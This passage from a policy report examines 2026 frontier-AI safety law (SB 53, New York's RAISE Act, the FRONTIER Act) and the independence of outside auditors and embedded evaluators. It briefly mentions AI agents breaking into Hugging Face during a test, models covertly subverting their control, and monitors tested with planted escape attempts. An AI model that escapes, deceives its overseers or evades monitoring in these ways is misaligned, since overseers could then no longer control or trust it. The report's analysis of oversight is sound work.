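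The Act does not require a company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could set its danger threshold far too high, such as at a model that can build a nuclear weapon without human help, and comply by describing the threshold and sticking to it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the Act against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks.

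The Act makes a large developer's framework legally binding, so a developer that breaks its own commitments now risks a penalty as well as its reputation. But this also gives company lawyers a reason to promise less. A firm can be sued if it writes "we will pause" and carries on, so its lawyers have reason to prefer "we will consider pausing", which carries little legal risk. Companies can also weaken a commitment later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

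California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, or whether a large developer has followed its framework. This rule could cover some of the worst kinds of paper safety. If an AI developer claimed to have a safeguard it lacked, as in the Nimrod's safety case, it would be making a false statement about how it manages risk.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that wrongly but honestly says a filter is running has acted in good faith, but it may struggle to show that the statement was reasonable if nobody ever checked. The exception therefore gives developers a legal reason to test their safeguards before describing them, which signing a risk report alone does not.

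However, the ban covers statements, and an argument can fail even when every statement in it is true. Even if Anthropic reported its employee survey accurately, the survey would still be weak evidence that the risk was very low.

### Who can complain, and what it costs

Employees may know that a company's statement is false before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

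If an employee shows that a protected complaint contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong but covers a limited set of people. Legislators removed contractors from it before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It is also poorly suited to a researcher who merely thinks the argument that the risk is low is weak, because a badly supported claim does not breach the Act and is not necessarily a danger.

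Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Since the Act defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, a single fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. For a company of this size, bad publicity and legal work would probably hurt more than the fine.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the two published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models used only inside the company, normally every three months. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on critical incidents, without naming the companies.

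*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind this design. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules by relying on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while giving public bodies the means to verify those disclosures.

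SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials can receive summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law gives neither a right to inspect a model or repeat a test. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 does not require them.

Ziosi and her co-authors partly accept this. They call the Act a first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They seem right about incidents, because most of the Act's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, the break-in would probably have counted as a critical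 incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The EU's Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

One of the Carnegie authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. The office needs people who understand frontier models, but few people do, and AI companies like Anthropic are hiring them too.

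### A claim that somebody can subpoena

The US has no federal law on frontier AI safety documents, but it has long forbidden businesses to deceive consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that ban, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

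Such an inquiry makes a written claim risky because officials can compare it with what the company knew at the time. Anthropic's private August report, for example, contained a doubt about the pace of its research that the public version left out. A company that expects someone to read both versions has a reason to put such doubts in the public one, whether or not the FTC looks at that passage. Even an inquiry that finds nothing wrong takes up lawyers' and executives' time, and Anthropic has said this one could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

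The FTC's approach to advertising also comes closer than SB 53 to testing an argument. Since 1984, its stated policy has required businesses to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a company cannot defend a safety claim merely by showing that its product turned out to be safe. Applying this rule to risk reports would address METR's complaint about a correct conclusion resting on inadequate evidence. But a risk report is not an advertisement, and it is uncertain how far the FTC could extend the rule.

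A ban on false statements can also make safety documents worse if the law doesn't require precision, because vague claims are safer to publish. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies will find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 requires them to summarise their assessments, so they cannot stay completely silent, but they can be vague. Larkfield's paper-only claim that its model "poses no significant cyber risk" would be very hard to prove false in court, whereas its red team disproved the more precise claim in nine days.

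That is a reason to combine California's ban with a duty to give reasons, as Europe requires. The ban gives companies an incentive to state those reasons truthfully. A developer subject to both cannot comply just by writing a sentence that nobody can check.

### New York's missing prohibition

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Enforcing that rule would have required someone to judge whether the model was safe enough, regardless of what the developer wrote in its safety documents.

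Lawmakers then passed an amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the whole article and substituted duties modelled on California's. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

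| | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer explain why the remaining risk is acceptable? | Yes, in every Model Report | No | No |
| Who reads the documents? | The AI Office, almost unredacted; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with redactions; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public, with redactions; a new state office for internal use |
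| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figures for New York's fines come from BillTrack50's summary of the bill. New York's other advantage is its new office, which is part of the state's financial regulator and can make rules. A developer in California chooses its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal models, but in New York the office must agree to the schedule. The office might eventually use its rules to require better explanations. For now, New York checks much the same things as California, with faster reporting and a larger fine for repeat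 offenders.

### The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's support for it

Congress is considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader bill called the Great American AI Act. Duties would increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors also want uniform national standards in place of differing state laws.

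The bill is still some way from becoming law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI gives its reasons in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June proposal which argues that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough. OpenAI wants developers to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", which would go further than SB 53.

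The annual audits OpenAI describes would check whether a company complies with the safety requirements, including whether it has followed its own framework. As OpenAI describes them, an auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a poor framework. OpenAI also proposes separate technical assessments of, for example, internal monitoring and how well safeguards work, which would come closer to testing the safety argument.

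OpenAI's proposal would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release. But the centre could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI gives sensible reasons for each of these limits, such as the difficulty of building a new institution quickly. Together, they would still let a company decide whether to release a dangerous model it had made.

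Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act's oversight would begin too late unless companies keep records as they make decisions and the verification is truly independent. An auditor who arrives a year after a release can learn little from a justification tidied up for the audit, but dated drafts and objections would show whether the argument came before the decision.

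### Box-ticking and promises that bind nobody

Opponents of legal duties can point to the Nimrod. Its safety case was compulsory, but the independent adviser still signed it without reading it. Some of SB 53's requirements could be met just as carelessly. Every transparency report must list the developer's website, the languages the model supports and the model's release date, which someone who knew nothing about the model's safety could fill in. Karnofsky complained that Anthropic's old requirements distorted safety work, and that complaint would apply more strongly to a rule the company could not change.

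There are also concrete reasons not to rely on voluntary documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause once it thought competitors would carry on. Some developers publish very little. A Future of Life Institute comparison of eight developers (2025) listed safety frameworks for only five. California's legislature gave this unevenness as a reason for SB 53. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it doesn't remove the problem.

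The Nimrod example supports the first argument less well than it seems to. It shows that a legal duty does not guarantee a good safety case, but nobody has shown that the ministry would have written a better one without the duty. More likely it would have written none. Even a bad compulsory document leaves a record that investigators can use, and without this one Haddon-Cave would have had less evidence of who knew about the fire hazard.

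Box-ticking is most likely where the law requires only that a document exist, since a company can comply without thinking. It is harder where the company must explain why a risk is acceptable, state what would change its conclusion and hand over raw test samples. Even then, lawyers can write a fluent explanation that means very little, and only a reader who understands the tests will notice. Europe's Code therefore has the best requirements of these texts, but its advantage over California's law depends on the AI Office sending back inadequate reports.

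It is too early to tell whether regulators will check if the evidence in safety documents supports their conclusions. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, New York's law has not taken effect, and California has not yet published its first summary of incidents. A fine for a late report would show only that regulators enforce deadlines. It would be much stronger evidence if a regulator read a punctual, complete and truthful report, found that its evidence did not support its conclusion, and made the company redo the work.

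## Outside auditors: access, independence and the right to publish, 2026

Most outside checking of AI companies depends on organisations that the companies choose to let in. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed turning this loose practice into a profession. Under their definition of an audit, outsiders with deep access to private information verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models, so they know the work well but also stand to benefit from demand for it.

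### What an audit would cover

Auditors would examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the organisation. A model could pass every test while its developer runs it internally without monitoring it, or stores it where thieves can copy it. The auditors would therefore examine software, including models the company never sells, as well as computing hardware and how executives make safety decisions. They would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

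Some audits involve much more checking than others, so the proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on a result.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The claims about those systems hold up, provided the company gave the auditor accurate information |
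| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risk across the company | The company's wider safety practices hold up, with less taken on trust |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and verifies more claims directly | Little depends on the company's word, though a serious deception could still succeed |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to detect deception as well as error | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

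Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Technical and organisational obstacles still prevent audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4, so no audit available today can rule out that a company is deceiving its auditor. BAE's handover of the Nimrod's safety case showed that such deception is a realistic possibility.

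An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks because companies change their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, auditors would attach conditions to each finding and treat it as expired when those conditions no longer hold. They would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, start a new review after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

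### METR's agreement with four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

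The companies could remove their private information from the public report but had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. It called these terms an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

METR acknowledged the arrangement's limits. A company could leave the project without public announcement at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, and a company that disliked its private report could easily have withdrawn. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

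Leaving out claims one cannot defend is good practice, but METR may have demanded more evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader commented on the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

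METR could publish one report about OpenAI without the company's approval, but this new freedom did not extend to the next. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests involved sensitive information. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each agreement to judge how independent an evaluator was.

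### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication.

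The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could reveal trade secrets or carry them to competitors. To prevent this, negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

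OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of this account, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

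The two sources were anonymous and described negotiating positions, which may have been tougher than the final contracts. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it keeps a veto over some reports, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had promised. A new auditing firm may well misunderstand a model, so the company should be able to point out mistakes before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Correcting an error doesn't require the power to block a report, however, and a new firm that hopes to be hired again is the least likely to resist when a company uses that power.

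The proposed ban on working inside two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would make evaluators more dependent on the one company they can work in. The public would also lose some of the benefit that Brundage and colleagues hope would come from auditors comparing companies and noticing when one has solved a problem that another still has.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Evaluators want to work inside companies because testing a finished model reveals too little. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. Feakins and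 colleagues had made a similar complaint about safety cases written only at release.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Much of the detail about their work comes from the assessors' own announcements and from the long extracts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

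| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
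| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Helping OpenAI's researchers fix problems may make its models safer, but it doesn't tell outsiders whether the models are safe.

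Transluce, a non-profit research lab, detailed the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

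Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because one reason for working inside the company is to learn about dangers before release. The public report will cover only models that people can already use. However, OpenAI's board committee on safety, which can halt a release, will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Apollo's terms are better in some respects. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

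That rule guards against publishing gossip or an employee's honest mistake. But some important facts about a safety argument, such as whether managers dismissed an objection, are hard to establish without an employee's account. OpenAI could refuse to confirm an embarrassing but accurate account, and readers would learn only that it had refused.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company had not approved in advance. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Assessors who can speak only to approved employees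 may never learn what to ask for.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot but a weaker defence of Altman's promise, because an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to colleagues. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

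### One part of one model's training

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, said that such evaluations might achieve little if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims, and Apollo's pilot with OpenAI followed that design. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its staff would examine four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

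In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

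OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, saying the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims.

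Comparing the four claims with the access Meinke described shows how much depends on the outcome:

| Claim that Apollo was to assess | What one part of one model's training could show |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Something about that part, but little about the rest of the training or other models |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Little, unless Apollo can also run or inspect those tests |
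| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Almost nothing, because the evidence is in records of how employees used the models |
| Monitors would detect reasoning behind subversion | Perhaps whether they work on that training data, but not whether they work elsewhere |

Chen's word "initial" may matter, because OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages and the narrow access might have been only a beginning. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI had announced access to "selected" models and training checkpoints, in the plural, as well as monitoring systems and researchers. OpenAI could decide how many to select, but one part of one model's training is a very narrow reading of that announcement. Talks were continuing in early December, so OpenAI could still widen the scope.

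If it does not, Apollo's reports could be accurate and still become paper safety. A company could tell the public that independent experts spent four months inside and found no sign of subversion, without mentioning how little they examined. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is the main protection against this. The dispute also shows that using this right has a downside, because Apollo had to criticise a company whose cooperation it needed for the rest of the project.

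### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an auditor with full access achieves little if the company ignores the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November, looks for evidence of this in 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

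Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

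The study counts a developer as having made no proper response if it quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the people who found it, so the 86% is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. Such fixes do happen in some form. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that British and American government testers found and developers addressed before release. Even if companies had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43%, would still lack an adequate response.

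Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, which is itself a problem because someone reading a developer's next safety argument needs to know whether a published flaw is still there. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs, like those in the food, drug and finance industries. An AI company could start by entering each outside finding in its hazard log. The auditor could then return to check whether the repair worked.

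### Hiring the auditor before writing the standard

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Date | What each company should have done |
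|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, so there is no penalty for missing a date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls are meant, among other things, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the break-in at Hugging Face.

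Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards in place. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verifying claims and judging practices against standards. An auditor who arrives in December can start verifying claims straight away. For example, they can check whether the company tested the same version of a model that it released, whether its published scores match the raw results, and whether each safeguard is running for every group of users. They can also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, as California law already requires.

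The auditor cannot yet decide whether the company's controls meet the accord's minimum standard, because that standard may not exist. Even in February, the audit's result will depend on what the company has written. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, adopts the standard "we monitor our models' access to outside systems", it could comply with a program whose alerts nobody reads. If it instead wrote "our monitor detects at least 95 of 100 planted escape attempts within ten minutes", an auditor could plant the attempts and count how many the monitor detects in time.

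Hiring the auditor first could therefore help if the auditor persuades the company to write the second kind of standard. But an auditor who helps draft a standard has a stake in its success, and may later be slow to notice that it is inadequate. To limit this, the auditor could comment on a draft in writing, leave the decision to the company, and publish the comments with the first audit.

The deadline may also encourage companies to count work they had already arranged. They had four weeks from the meeting to hire someone, whereas OpenAI announced its assessors about nine weeks after Altman's promise and was still arguing with one of them in December. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. That seems reasonable if the assessments become broad enough, but otherwise a company could meet the deadline by letting an outsider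 examine a small part of one model.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

In these arrangements, the company decides who examines it and how much they see, with some exceptions. For example, Anthropic's trust must approve the outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, and METR can choose what to investigate within OpenAI's training run. But a company that dislikes a careful evaluator can usually find a more agreeable one next time. Brundage and colleagues propose making this harder with standard contracts, disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors.

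Payment is the most obvious source of influence. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the headline of a Next Web article, Anthropic is paying the firm and has acknowledged that this is not how it should work. Transluce avoids the problem by working for free. That may suit a six-week pilot by a non-profit, but thorough audits of every major developer would need far more staff than donors are likely to fund.

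Refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent, because it still depends on the developer for access. Transluce, for example, needs OpenAI's agreement to carry out the fuller assessment it hopes to do in 2027. METR was restrained in its report on the four companies because it wanted to preserve relationships, which would matter even if no money changed hands. Funding from another source would help only if evaluators could also count on access.

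Companies have a strong argument for keeping some control over who evaluates them and what is published. An evaluator who leaks a training method could help a careless competitor build dangerous models faster, and one who describes a safeguard in detail could show criminals how to get past it. If outsiders picked the evaluators and published whatever they liked, companies would have good reason to show evaluators as little as possible. Companies may also fear that an unfamiliar auditor will misunderstand a test and cause an unjustified scandal.

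These concerns justify a developer's control over which auditors get access and what confidential information is released, but not over the auditors' conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers see sensitive information under strict terms. A developer could screen individual auditors for security risks and remove technical details from the public report. The auditor could still publish the conclusion, explain what the cuts concealed and send the full text to the board. Transluce's agreement is fairly close to this, except that it bans publishing results about internal models.

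Taking the choice of auditor away from the company is harder. Developers could pay into a common fund from which a separate body appoints auditors for fixed terms. The body would need expertise and enough independence to refuse the industry's preferred candidates. Brundage and colleagues want an organisation to supervise the auditors themselves, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless work, which would give auditors a reason not to be too agreeable. A law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could require audits, but companies could still shop around for an auditor unless the law also covered how auditors are chosen.

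The dismissal of auditors would be an easier problem to address soon. Companies listed in the United States have to disclose when they dismiss their financial auditor and whether the two had disagreed. AI developers could accept the same rule in their contracts with auditors now, without waiting for Congress or revealing technical secrets. They could still end an audit that was going badly, but they would have to do so publicly, and the auditor could give its own account of why.
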